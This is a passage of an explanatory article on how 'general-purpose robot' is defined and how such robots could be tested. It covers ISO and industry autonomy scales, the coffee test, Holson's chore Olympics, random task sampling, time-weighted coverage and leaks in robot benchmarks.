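# What makes a robot general-purpose, and whether it needs artificial general intelligence

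## What people mean by a general-purpose robot

A general-purpose robot is, roughly, one that can do many different jobs in places nobody set up for it. People who use the term disagree about how many jobs it must do, in which places, and how well. About 5 million industrial robots were at work in factories in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics. The large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted or remote-controlled routines, according to a 2026 assessment by the research group Epoch AI. Makers of humanoid robots promise more versatility. *General-Purpose*, a glossary entry from Humanoid, one of these companies, describes a single machine that does multi-step work in homes, warehouses and clinics without being reprogrammed for each task.

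The shared word "general" makes it easy to confuse a general-purpose robot with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks (definitions differ on whether physical work counts). A robot that could do most household and factory work might need AGI, or it might need much less. Settling the question requires first specifying what the robot has to do.

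### How a robot is controlled

A robot has a body and a control system. The arm, or manipulator, positions a tool called the end effector, such as a gripper, welding gun or spray gun. A mobile base on wheels or legs moves the arm around. A humanoid has two arms and two legs, though some people also use the word for a two-armed robot on wheels. A robot's whole physical form is called its embodiment.

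The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes a usable vocabulary for describing a robot's control system in *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), which is written for people who draft laws. A motion is a single movement, such as turning a joint to tilt the gripper. An action is a series of motions that accomplishes something, such as reaching out, closing the gripper and lifting the arm to pick up a box. A task is a series of actions that achieves a goal, such as stocking a shelf by opening the box, picking out the items, carrying them over and putting them in place.

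Turning a task into joint movements takes three steps. Action planning breaks the task into actions and determines which objects to handle and in what order. Motion planning breaks each action into motions. Motion control makes the joints carry out those motions accurately. On a traditional factory arm, a programmer does all the planning beforehand and the machine supplies only the motion control. More capable software also plans the motions, so the gripper can still grasp a box that arrives five centimetres too far to the left. The most autonomous systems plan the actions as well.

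The software that does this is increasingly a policy, a trained program that determines the robot's next action from what it senses. Engineers typically collect examples of a job done well and adjust the program until its output resembles them, rather than writing out its rules by hand. Many of the examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. In Design World's *Robotics Handbook 2025* (2025), Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Atlas humanoid, describes the process as a loop of gathering data from teleoperation and simulation, training policies, and evaluating whether they work. A person can also teleoperate a robot simply to get a job done, and on film that robot may look just like an autonomous one.

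A policy can learn a single job from scratch, whereas a robot foundation model starts from broad data on many tasks. Engineers then use the model directly or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data from one task, place or robot. One common design, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes AI companies fine-tuning their existing vision and language models with robot data. Among the other approaches Epoch AI lists, 1X derives actions from a model that first learned to generate video, and Skild AI pretrains in simulation on many robot bodies. Most leading robot models have roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest language models have trillions. According to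 the research firm SemiAnalysis, robot models are smaller because they have to run in real time on affordable hardware inside the robot.

Broad training seems to help. Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, over 1,800 real-world trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a foundation model matched or beat single-task specialists on nearly all tasks. But that model had been fine-tuned, and on harder tasks the best results still come from models with extra training on the specific task.

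The larger goal is transfer, meaning success on objects, places, tasks or robots that were absent from training. Anyone claiming transfer has to specify what was new. Shaastra reports that a two-armed robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model dunked a toy basketball without having seen anything related to basketball. But the underlying language model's training data presumably included plenty of text and pictures about basketball, so the toy and the movement were more likely what was new. Transfer to a new toy and movement would still be impressive, but it is a smaller claim than transfer to an entirely new subject.

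### Hardware, models and finished robots

People apply "general-purpose" to a robot's hardware, to the model that controls it, and to the work the finished robot can do. A robot can be general-purpose in one of these senses without being so in the others.

The hardware sense is the oldest and has an international standard behind it. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", for use in industrial automation. "Multipurpose" is a very modest claim here. The 2021 edition no longer defines the word, so Müller (2025), in the International Federation of Robotics' statistical yearbook *World Robotics 2025*, uses the 2012 edition's definition, "capable of being adapted to a different application with physical alteration". "Reprogrammable" means that somebody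 can change the robot's programmed motions without such alteration. Under these definitions, a robot counts as multipurpose if a technician can adapt it to a different application by changing its tool and loading a new program.

The definition does exclude single-purpose transfer machines. According to IEEE's *Industrial robots*, a reference page from the engineers' association, robots differ from these machines in being reprogrammable, whereas no change of software can switch a transfer machine to a different part or process. This distinction is useful in a factory, but the humanoid companies mean much more than reprogrammability when they call a robot general-purpose.

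Epoch AI's example of a narrow robot is a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Under the ISO vocabulary that arm is multipurpose, because people can replace its welding gun with a gripper and write a new program that has it move parts instead. But people have to do all of the adapting. If the arm is given a different car frame and still runs its old program, it will weld where the old joint was, unless somebody has added sensors and software to use them.

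The term was already in use in 1954, when George Devol's patent specification for Unimate, the first industrial robot, described "a more or less general purpose machine that has universal application" to jobs that need cyclic control (quoted in Tedium, 2018). By 1961 a 4,000-pound Unimate was moving die castings and welding them to car bodies at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*. Devol's sense of the term covered a welding arm, so a robot can be general-purpose in that sense without being able to tidy a stranger's kitchen.

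A newer use of the phrase refers to the control model. RoboCat, a Google model, can learn several tasks on several different robotic arms, and Freethink covered it under the headline *Google’s “RoboCat” will power new general purpose robots*. The software is general in the sense that one trained model runs on many machines, so a developer doesn't have to start again with each new arm. That doesn't mean any one of those machines does many jobs. A model could run on ten kinds of arm and only make them drop blocks into a bin in the laboratory where it was trained.

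In the remaining sense, a general-purpose robot is a single machine that can do many jobs in unfamiliar places. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's AI researchers, uses this sense when it contrasts "single-function" robots with agents that carry out diverse tasks in new environments. Sanctuary AI's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots* shows why new environments are so demanding. Engineers can build a special-purpose robot's surroundings around it, so that the same things turn up in the same spots all day, while a general-purpose robot has to cope with whatever is there. Such a robot might use software that runs on no other machine and have a hand that can't be swapped for a different tool, but it would still be general-purpose in the sense that matters to someone who wants help at home.

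### Scales that grade robots by degree

Several groups have replaced the yes-or-no label with a set of levels. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (July 30, 2025), by Ciminelli, Ryu and Ghilduta with analysts at SemiAnalysis, divides robots into five levels by the capability that each level unlocks. In ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* (2026), Ciminelli said that one motive for the work was that people tend to see industrial automation as either bespoke technology or science fiction. Levels can also describe the machines in between. *A Survey* (2025), a review by Long, Zhao and colleagues of how robots learn from simulators, proposes five grades, IR-L0 to IR-L4. The Foundation for American Innovation offers three classes, worded for use in statutes.

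| Scale | Lowest step | Steps between | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciminelli and colleagues, Levels 0 to 4 | Scripted, single-purpose motion | Picking and placing; moving around and inspecting large sites; low-skill handling work | Delicate work that depends on force |
| Long and colleagues, IR-L0 to IR-L4 | Fixed programs or remote control, as in industrial welding | Simple rule-following, as in cleaning robots; switching between tasks on a spoken command; inferring what a person wants | Full autonomy in any environment, with advanced social ability |
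| Foundation for American Innovation, three classes | Non-autonomous: a person plans both motions and actions | Low-autonomy: the software plans the motions | High-autonomy: the software plans the actions too |

Ciminelli and colleagues use commercial criteria to draw the boundaries between levels. A robot has to do the work reliably, and then fast enough to justify its cost. According to SemiAnalysis, low-skill labour was in early pilots in mid-2025 and the top level was still in research. TBPN Digest's *The five-level robotics autonomy framework* (2025) gives unscrewing a bottle cap as an example of that top level.

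This is a sensible way for a buyer or an investor to sort the market, but it is an incomplete measure of generality because it grades the difficulty of the work rather than its variety. Each level builds on the ones below, but Ciminelli and colleagues also say that a robot may target the tasks of a single level. A machine that did nothing but unscrew bottle caps in one recycling plant would still be doing Level 4 work. SemiAnalysis also uses the term "general-purpose autonomy" below the top level, for robots that navigate and inspect large sites and need not pick anything up. It keeps "any task" for the top level.

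Long and colleagues grade robots on four things: autonomy, the difficulty of the task, adaptability to the environment, and social understanding. In their scheme all four rise together, but in actual robots they don't always. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, rarely needs a person's help and works in a zone that people do not enter. Its autonomy would put it high on the scale and its social understanding at the bottom, so no single grade describes it.

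The top grade, IR-L4, raises a more serious difficulty because Long and colleagues list AGI frameworks among its technical requirements. Anyone who used IR-L4 as the test of a general-purpose robot would therefore make AGI a requirement by definition, without examining any robots.

The classes from the Foundation for American Innovation are the clearest of the three because they measure one thing. A control system is high-autonomy if it generates sequences of actions that no person individually specified and works out for itself which objects to handle. Someone drafting a bill combines this class with a definition of the body, such as a bipedal robot under a high-autonomy control system. Cars, drones and anything that propels itself in water fall outside the scheme. Autonomy belongs to the software, so the same arm changes class when its owner loads a different program, and a bill can cover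 the robot as deployed, any hardware capable of running high-autonomy software, or the software alone. These distinctions are useful to legislators, but neither the body nor the autonomy class indicates how many jobs a robot can do or in how many places.

### Autonomy and breadth

Autonomy concerns who makes the decisions during a job, while breadth is the range of jobs, objects and places the robot can handle. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention, and adds that its degree can be evaluated "for a particular application". A robot with only one application can therefore be rated fully autonomous.

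The Foundation for American Innovation's example of high autonomy is a robot that, when told to load the dishwasher, figures out which items to pick up and where to put them in the rack. The robot qualifies because it plans its own actions, but the definition doesn't require it to load a dishwasher in another home or do a different task, such as wiping the table.

Commercial machines have the same profile. Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person can, but Epoch AI points out that it is autonomous only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Vulcan is harder to classify because it handles a wide variety of objects, from rigid ones like books to fragile ones like a bag of Skittles, but its jobs and locations hardly vary. It performs each operation at close to human speed. Based on interviews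 with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that robots in warehouse deployments of this sort are more than 99% reliable.

So breadth has several dimensions. McCormick, in the newsletter *Not Boring*, calls it variability and breaks it down into what the robot handles, where it works, how complex the task is and who is around. Engineers in aerospace and self-driving already specify such things in an operational design domain, a formal statement of the conditions under which a system can operate. A claim that a robot is general-purpose would be much easier to assess if it included one.

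A robot can also do a wide range of tasks without being autonomous. A skilled person teleoperating a humanoid might do the laundry in one house and the dishes in the next, while the robot's own software plans none of it. The Foundation for American Innovation would class that system as non-autonomous, and ISO counts a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. A video of ten chores in ten homes is therefore evidence of what the hardware can do, but it is evidence of what the software can do only if the software was in control.

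### Why a forecast or a law needs more than the label

Forecasters can't check whether "general-purpose robots will be on sale by 2030" came true unless they have defined "general-purpose". Humanoid uses the term for robots that adapt to "a wide range of tasks, tools, and environments". Sanctuary AI means robots that can do any work a person can, and Ciminelli and colleagues mean robots that can do "any task in any domain". Under the loosest definition, a company could claim success now. Under the strictest, the prediction would be false if there were even one job the robot couldn't do, such as dentistry.

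Forecasters can't settle it by watching robots work either, unless they have decided what to look for. Epoch AI warns that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may perform it unreliably in deployment. Most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and Epoch AI advises assuming that skills don't transfer unless somebody has explicitly shown that they do. If a forecasting question about household robots were resolved by a launch video, the answer would depend in good part on how the video was edited.

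A law that regulated "general-purpose" robots would have an unclear scope. The Foundation for American Innovation already warns lawmakers against using several familiar terms. It considers "service robot", which ISO defines as a robot that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, far too broad for a law aimed at particular capabilities, and it finds no agreed industry definition of "industrial robot". "General-purpose" would be a worse legal term than either. If a court read it in the sense of ISO's "multipurpose", the statute would cover the 5 million robot arms already installed in factories. If the court took it to mean able to do many jobs in unfamiliar places, it would have to decide how many jobs and what failure rate qualify, standards the statute did not set. A manufacturer could also advertise a machine as general-purpose and then tell the regulator, with some justification,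 that it only folds laundry.

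## Choosing the tasks the robot must do

A test can include only a tiny fraction of the tasks people might want a general-purpose robot to do, so those tasks have to represent the rest. Anyone writing a standard for these robots could pick a single task so hard that success would suggest competence at many others, write a fixed list of tasks, or draw a random sample from a large collection of them.

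### One hard job: coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The best-known single task is the coffee test, in which a robot walks into a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes it as a test for AGI "often attributed" to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. But in his original remark, made in a 2007 interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, Wozniak predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length. He reasoned that people spend 10 or 20 years learning everything the task involves, and that a computer would have to go through the same learning, including taking wrong turns on the way to the kitchen.

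Participants at a meeting on milestones for AGI, held at the University of Tennessee, later turned the prediction into a test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives its rules. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's developers and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot has to ring or knock, explain why it has come, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Wozniak also dared entrepreneurs to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his house in Silicon Valley, according to Assembly Magazine.

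Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is much harder than operating a coffee machine. The robot has to recognise a jar of grounds it has never seen, in a cupboard whose door might slide or swing, and it may have to work out which cupboard from the householder's gesture. It has to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup while watching the level. If there are no filters, it has to find another way to make the coffee. In most robotics experiments the engineers have already defined the problem, but here, as Foresight Institute puts it, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

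The argument that success is a sign of generality was partly economic. Foresight Institute concedes that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but points out that building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper. Nobody would pay for a hand-coded solution, so a robot that passed would almost certainly have learned to make coffee by some general method, which would also let it learn similar chores.

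That argument has become weaker. Charcoal Design had already objected to Wozniak that a machine does not necessarily have to learn a very complex task for itself. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without learning the game as he did, because its programmers had built the necessary knowledge into it. The more serious problem is that developers can now collect demonstrations of the one job they care about, which is cheaper than hand-coding it. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a teleoperated robot so that humanoids can learn from the recordings.

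Suppose a company hired a few hundred people like Flores and sent them into a few thousand kitchens. The resulting policy might cope with cafetières, capsule machines, moka pots, sticking drawers and requests for oat milk. The robot could pass the coffee test in most homes, but its training would not have included beds, washing machines or brooms. If asked to change the sheets, it would very likely do nothing useful. A pass would show that the robot can do one job in many places and with many objects.

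Some of the skills, such as opening cupboards, pouring and asking where things are kept, would carry over to other chores, so the company could probably add a second kitchen job with less data than the first one took. But that doesn't help a buyer who wants the sheets changed today. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that seeing a robot perform well on one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human".

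A robot that isn't general-purpose can already do parts of the coffee test. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a single arm with seven movable joints that interprets a spoken request, searches a kitchen for a mug, works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and mixes measured amounts of coffee and water. It carries on if somebody moves the mug. The arm is impressive, but in the demonstration it doesn't have to ring a doorbell, find the kitchen or do a second job.

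A single hard job is still useful as a test. It is easy to understand, it can be run in an afternoon, and two observers will usually agree on the result. Forecasters like such tests for these reasons (one Metaculus question about AGI includes assembling a model car). The test is also more informative when the robot fails than when it succeeds, because a household robot that can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a poor candidate for the label "general-purpose", whatever else it can do.

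### A fixed list: Holson's "Olympics"

The obvious fix is to add more jobs. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15, after being disappointed by the World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots competed at sports such as kickboxing. Holson argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that people mostly want robots to do their chores, so he filmed himself doing chores and offered medals to the first robots to match him.

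Holson chose tasks that he thought would need abilities missing from robots trained on teleoperated demonstrations. This training typically uses hundreds of recordings of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. He thought that robots trained this way could not sense force well at the wrist, had little control of individual fingers, had no sense of touch, and were precise only to about one to three centimetres. Folding towels doesn't need any of the abilities they lacked, which helps explain why so many companies had videos of it.

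| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Completed by Physical Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever | Gold |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside-out | Straighten a dress shirt's sleeve, hang it and do up a button | Bronze, silver |
| Basic tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Pick the right key from a ring and turn it in a lock | All three |
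| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without tools | Silver |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan | All three |

An entry had to be a single uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot working autonomously and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson did. Industrial orange peelers were ineligible.

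He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. The last column of the table shows how far Physical Intelligence had got by December 2025, when it published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. It had fine-tuned its latest robot foundation model, based on π0.6, on data collected for each task. Most tasks needed under nine hours of data, and the sock took about eight. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company completed 11 of the 15 tasks, while the table has ten. The eleventh is probably the orange. The robot peeled it with a tool because its gripper couldn't do it, and Physical Intelligence didn't count it because of the rule against tools. The hardware also couldn't handle the dress shirt, because the gripper is too wide to go up the sleeve.

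The robot was unreliable. On average, it finished a task in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through. A robot that succeeds about half the time needs about two tries, on average, to produce a good video, so it could meet the medal rules while being too unreliable to work unsupervised. Physical Intelligence says that the policies are often inconsistent and that it did not do everything possible to raise the success rate.

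For comparison, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, without broad robot training, on the same challenge. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. This is good evidence that broad training on robot data makes new tasks much easier to learn. The company calls the challenge a good test of generalist capability because someone else chose the tasks and no earlier robot had demonstrated them, and it is right in those respects.

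But the robot had hours of practice at each job before it was filmed. The company also refers to "policies", plural, and used a fixed robot for some tasks and a mobile one for others, so it may not have had a single machine that could do them all. The result shows that a skilled team can teach this model a new short job within days, but an owner who wants carrots peeled that evening has neither a team nor eight hours of recordings.

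The episode also shows that experts can misjudge what a task requires. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. Cameras near the fingers may let the policy judge force from how the rubber fingertips and the bread deform. The ranking was debatable too, since Physical Intelligence thought the silver-medal sandwich was harder than the gold-medal key. If a task is chosen because it seems to require an ability robots lack, a robot may find a way to do it without that ability, and the task then no longer tests what its author intended.

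A fixed list gives different robots the same tasks, so people can compare them and track progress over time, but it becomes outdated. Holson issued a second, harder set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* within months of the first, with tasks such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, or cooking one sunny-side up and sliding it onto a plate. Changing the tasks is reasonable for a competition meant to push the field forward, but it would cause problems in a law or a forecasting question because the meaning of "general-purpose" would change with each new list.

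### A sample from a large stock

Holson chose his 15 tasks for being difficult in interesting ways, so the share a robot completes, even if it's all of them, isn't an estimate of the share of chores it could do. To get that estimate, a tester needs to draw jobs at random from a long inventory.

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, proposed an inventory of this kind in 2005. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His examples, from a list of American job classifications, include roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal and geographer. Foresight Institute notes that one entry, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", already includes the coffee test. Scoring a machine by the fraction of a long list it can do is still a good idea, but the list would need pruning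 for robots, since a paralegal's work is mostly reading and writing. Whole occupations are also too large to test in an afternoon.

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark for simulated household robots that a team led from Stanford University built, has a list of tasks closer to what a tester needs. The team gathered about 2,000 everyday activities from sources such as time-use surveys and the how-to site wikiHow. It then asked 1,461 people how much they would like a robot to do each activity for them, and used the answers to choose 1,000. Tedious cleaning jobs ranked near the top, while games and other pastimes ranked near the bottom.

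Under this procedure, the people who build robots don't choose the tasks, so they can't favor the ones their robots do well. The procedure also ties the test to a particular purpose. A list of chores that people would like to hand over works for judging a household helper, but it is a poor guide to whether a robot could do most physical work, because it leaves out jobs such as roofing and surgery.

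With an inventory, a tester can estimate how much a robot can do from a random sample of activities. Suppose the tester draws 50 of the 1,000 activities at random and the robot can do 30 of them. The best estimate is that it can do 60% of the whole inventory. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or roughly 14 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 46% and 74%. Drawing 200 activities would halve the margin. If the robot managed all 50, the tester could be about 95% confident that it could do at least 94% of the inventory. These calculations assume that the robot either can or can't do each activity, and they get more complicated if it succeeds only some of the time. A tester can't make them from a single task, such as making a cup of coffee, or from 15 tasks that an expert picked by hand.

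The accuracy of the estimate still depends on which tasks the inventory includes. In their review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain find that companies have deployed navigation commercially, with robots delivering food in several cities, but not most industrial and household tasks. Today's robots would therefore score higher on an inventory with many delivery and patrol tasks than on one with many laundry tasks. The people who run a test should publish the inventory and explain how they built it, even if they keep secret which tasks they drew from it.

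So far BEHAVIOR-1K's own competition has not used the inventory in this way. For the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the organisers picked 50 of the activities and released 10,000 recorded demonstrations, 200 for each. Competitors ran their policies on a simulated two-armed robot on wheels. The score for each attempt was the share of the activity's goal conditions that the robot had satisfied by the end. A robot that put three of four required plates on the table would score 0.75, even though it had not finished the task.

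The winning entry, a fine-tuned version of an earlier Physical Intelligence model, averaged about 26%. That figure includes partial credit, so the robot finished at most about a quarter of its attempts, and very likely fewer. The tasks are long household jobs that involve moving between rooms, so they are harder in that respect than turning a sock inside-out. The result is only loosely comparable to Physical Intelligence's 72% progress, because the tasks, robots and scoring all differ. Still, 26% after 200 demonstrations of every activity suggests that robots were still far from mastering whole chores, as opposed to the short manipulation skills within them.

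Competitors knew all 50 activities beforehand and had training data for each, so the challenge tested a fixed list, though one taken from a good inventory. The arrangement of the objects could still change between attempts. The score is weak evidence of how the same policies would do on the other 950 activities in the inventory.

### Keeping the tasks new

A random draw works only if the robot's developers don't know which activities were drawn. Once they know, they can collect eight hours of data on each of the 50 activities, or 400 hours in total, which is a small expense for a well-funded company. The robot would then do much better on those 50 than on the rest, so its score would no longer show how well it does on the whole inventory. This can happen without any cheating, because developers normally practise for a published test.

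Developers who know the task in advance can improve a robot's performance even without extra training. In an early air-fryer experiment reported by Business Ghana, Physical Intelligence's researchers raised a robot's success rate from 5% to 95% by spending about half an hour improving their instructions to the model. If a tester lets developers refine their instructions for each task, the robot's score partly reflects the developers' skill at writing them.

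Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 1.5, a vision-language-action model it released in 2025, on new tasks. It tested separately how the model handled changes to the scene, the wording of instructions and the movements required, then gave it whole tasks absent from its training data. This last category is the hardest because several things are new at once. A robot might recognise an unfamiliar brush and interpret the word "scrub" correctly but fail to make the right wrist movement. As in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the robot earned partial credit for progress.

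Results of this kind are much closer to what "general-purpose" is supposed to mean than results on practised tasks. But the developer picked the tasks, and only the developer knows everything in the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a task was new, as with the toy basketball. Having someone else draw the tasks after the developer has frozen the model solves this, because the developer can't practise them. The tester can publish the tasks after each round and retire them. Scores from different rounds are then harder to compare, because one draw may be harder than another, so it would be sensible to keep a few tasks secret and reuse them in each round.

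Demanding success without practice may be too strict, however. Even a competent cook who has never made dumplings will want to watch someone fold a few. A standard could therefore allow a small, fixed amount of teaching, such as fewer than ten demonstrations of a new recipe. That would distinguish a robot an owner could teach over a weekend from one that needs a data-collection team.

The limit should cover both the number of demonstrations and their total time, because the owner has to give them. If turning a sock inside-out takes a minute, eight hours of data contains nearly 500 demonstrations, about fifty times the allowance. But nine demonstrations of a 40-minute stew take six hours.

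### Counting chores and counting hours

A robot's score on a sample of chores is the fraction of those chores it can do, which people can easily mistake for the fraction of the work. For example, an invented household spends 20 hours a week on ten kinds of chore, with cooking and cleaning taking the most time, as they do in real time-use surveys.

| Chore | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.0 |
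| Cleaning rooms | 4.0 |
| Washing up and clearing the kitchen | 3.0 |
| Laundry | 3.0 |
| Tidying | 2.0 |
| Making beds | 0.6 |
| Taking out the rubbish | 0.4 |
| Feeding the cat | 0.4 |
| Watering the plants | 0.3 |
| Bringing in and sorting the post | 0.3 |

A robot that can do the first five chores and a robot that can do the last five each cover half the kinds of chore. But the last five take only 2 of the 20 hours, so the second robot could save the household at most 10% of its chore time, while the first could save up to 90%. Saying only that each robot "does half of all household chores" would make them seem equally useful.

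Let hᵢ be the hours a household spends on chore i, and let dᵢ be 1 if the robot can do that chore and 0 if it can't. With n kinds of chore, coverage by count is Σdᵢ / n, while coverage by hours is Σhᵢdᵢ / Σhᵢ. The two are equal when every chore takes equally long, but they differ when a few chores take up most of the week and the robot can do only the others. Early robots are likely to fit this pattern, because a short, self-contained job such as taking out the rubbish usually has fewer steps that can go wrong than cooking dinner. Nilsson's employment test has the same problem on a larger scale, since his fraction gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople.

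Coverage by count also depends on how finely somebody divides the work. A reader who commented on Holson's list broke the laundry down into 13 steps, starting with searching the house for the children's socks and including the sorting, the detergent, the dryer settings and the lint screen. Folding was part of one step near the end. A robot that only folds could score 1 out of 1 on an inventory with the entry "fold laundry", but 0 out of 1 if the entry were "do the laundry". Splitting the laundry into 13 entries would also give it 13 times the weight of cooking, if cooking stayed a single entry. Counting hours largely avoids this problem, because splitting three hours of laundry into more entries doesn't change the total.

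Hours aren't a perfect measure either. Some people enjoy cooking and would rather have a robot clean the bathroom, a preference that BEHAVIOR-1K's survey records but a time diary doesn't. An hour of the robot's help may also take twenty minutes of the owner's time for fetching, supervising and wiping up. Hours are the better measure for forecasting how much housework robots will take over, but the number of different jobs is still useful for assessing versatility, so a standard should report both.

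A tester can pick a random hour from a large collection of time diaries and test the robot on whatever the person was doing in that hour. Chores then come up in proportion to the time they take, rather than with equal chances, so the robot's pass rate directly estimates its coverage by hours. In the invented household, cooking would come up in about 30% of draws and watering the plants in fewer than 2%.

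## Testing in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects

A robot that has practised a chore in one kitchen may fail at the same chore in another, where the counter is higher and the drawers have different handles. A standard for general-purpose robots therefore has to specify places and objects as well as tasks, and the tester has to make sure all three are new to the robot.

### What can be new

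Even a simple task like putting a carrot on a plate can vary in many ways. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts 22 kinds of change by whether they alter what the cameras see, the instruction, or how an expert would have to move. The table gives some examples.

| What changes | Example | Camera image | Instruction | Movements |
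|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting or colours | A dim lamp, a red tablecloth | Changes | Same | Same |
| Wording | "The orange object" instead of "the carrot" | Same | Changes | Same |
| Hidden properties | A heavier or more slippery carrot | Same | Same | Change |
| Furniture | A higher table | Changes | Same | Change |
| Position or shape of the object | A carrot lying the other way round | Changes | Same | Change |
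| Kind of object | A courgette | Changes | Changes | Change |

A test that only changes the tablecloth is much easier than one that raises the table, but a company could describe either as a test in a "new scene". Testers can easily overlook hidden properties. A damp towel looks much like a dry one, but it is heavier and its layers stick together. An object's state matters too, since a policy trained only on flat towels may fail to find the corners of a crumpled one.

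Gao and colleagues complain that researchers each choose their own changes, often without explaining why, so two robots said to "generalise" may have passed quite different tests. A new home makes most of these changes at once. That makes the test realistic, but when the robot fails, nobody can tell whether the bed height or the lighting caused the failure. A tester can find out by going back to a familiar room and changing one thing at a time.

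### How familiarity leaks into a test

A test leaks when the training data included something the tester believes is new. In the simplest case, the developer has recorded demonstrations in the test home. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five popular simulated benchmarks and found several leaks that are harder to spot.

One of these, SimplerEnv, tests policies in a simulated copy of a real laboratory setup. Developers usually train on recordings of real robots, so their policies have to transfer from the real world to the simulator. But the rules don't restrict the training data, so a high score doesn't by itself show transfer. X-VLA, a broadly trained model with 0.9 billion parameters, succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts. Jiang and colleagues then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, with no robot training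 other than 120 demonstrations recorded in the simulator under nearly the same conditions as the test. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, without having to transfer from the real world as X-VLA did.

In CALVIN, another benchmark, a robot handles coloured blocks. During training the blocks can start anywhere within a certain range, but in the official test they always start in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. The new positions were no more unusual than those in training, so the original score had depended partly on the official test's fixed arrangement.

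A policy can also score well without the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. LIBERO is meant to test whether robots follow instructions, but Jiang and colleagues' small model, which couldn't read the instructions and identified each task by a number, came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of four sets of tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that reported scores above 90% on the same benchmark largely reflect memorisation. A capable robot would also score above 90%, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so the score is poor evidence of whether a robot is capable.

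Similar leaks could happen in a real home. A tester might put the toys in the same five spots every time, or use towels from a shop that also supplied the developer's laboratory. The developer might train ten versions of a policy, try them all in the test homes and report the best one. Keeping the homes and objects secret until the developer has frozen the policy helps, as it does with tasks. Varying the starting arrangement also helps.

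If a robot is trained in the home where it is tested, the result is useless as evidence about other homes. Training there is still reasonable if the robot only has to work in that home, just as a factory owner only needs a robot to work in their own factory.

### Practice in more homes: π0.5

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could clean homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which controls a two-armed robot on wheels. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included recordings of stationary arms in other homes and of various robots in laboratories, as well as captioned pictures from the web.

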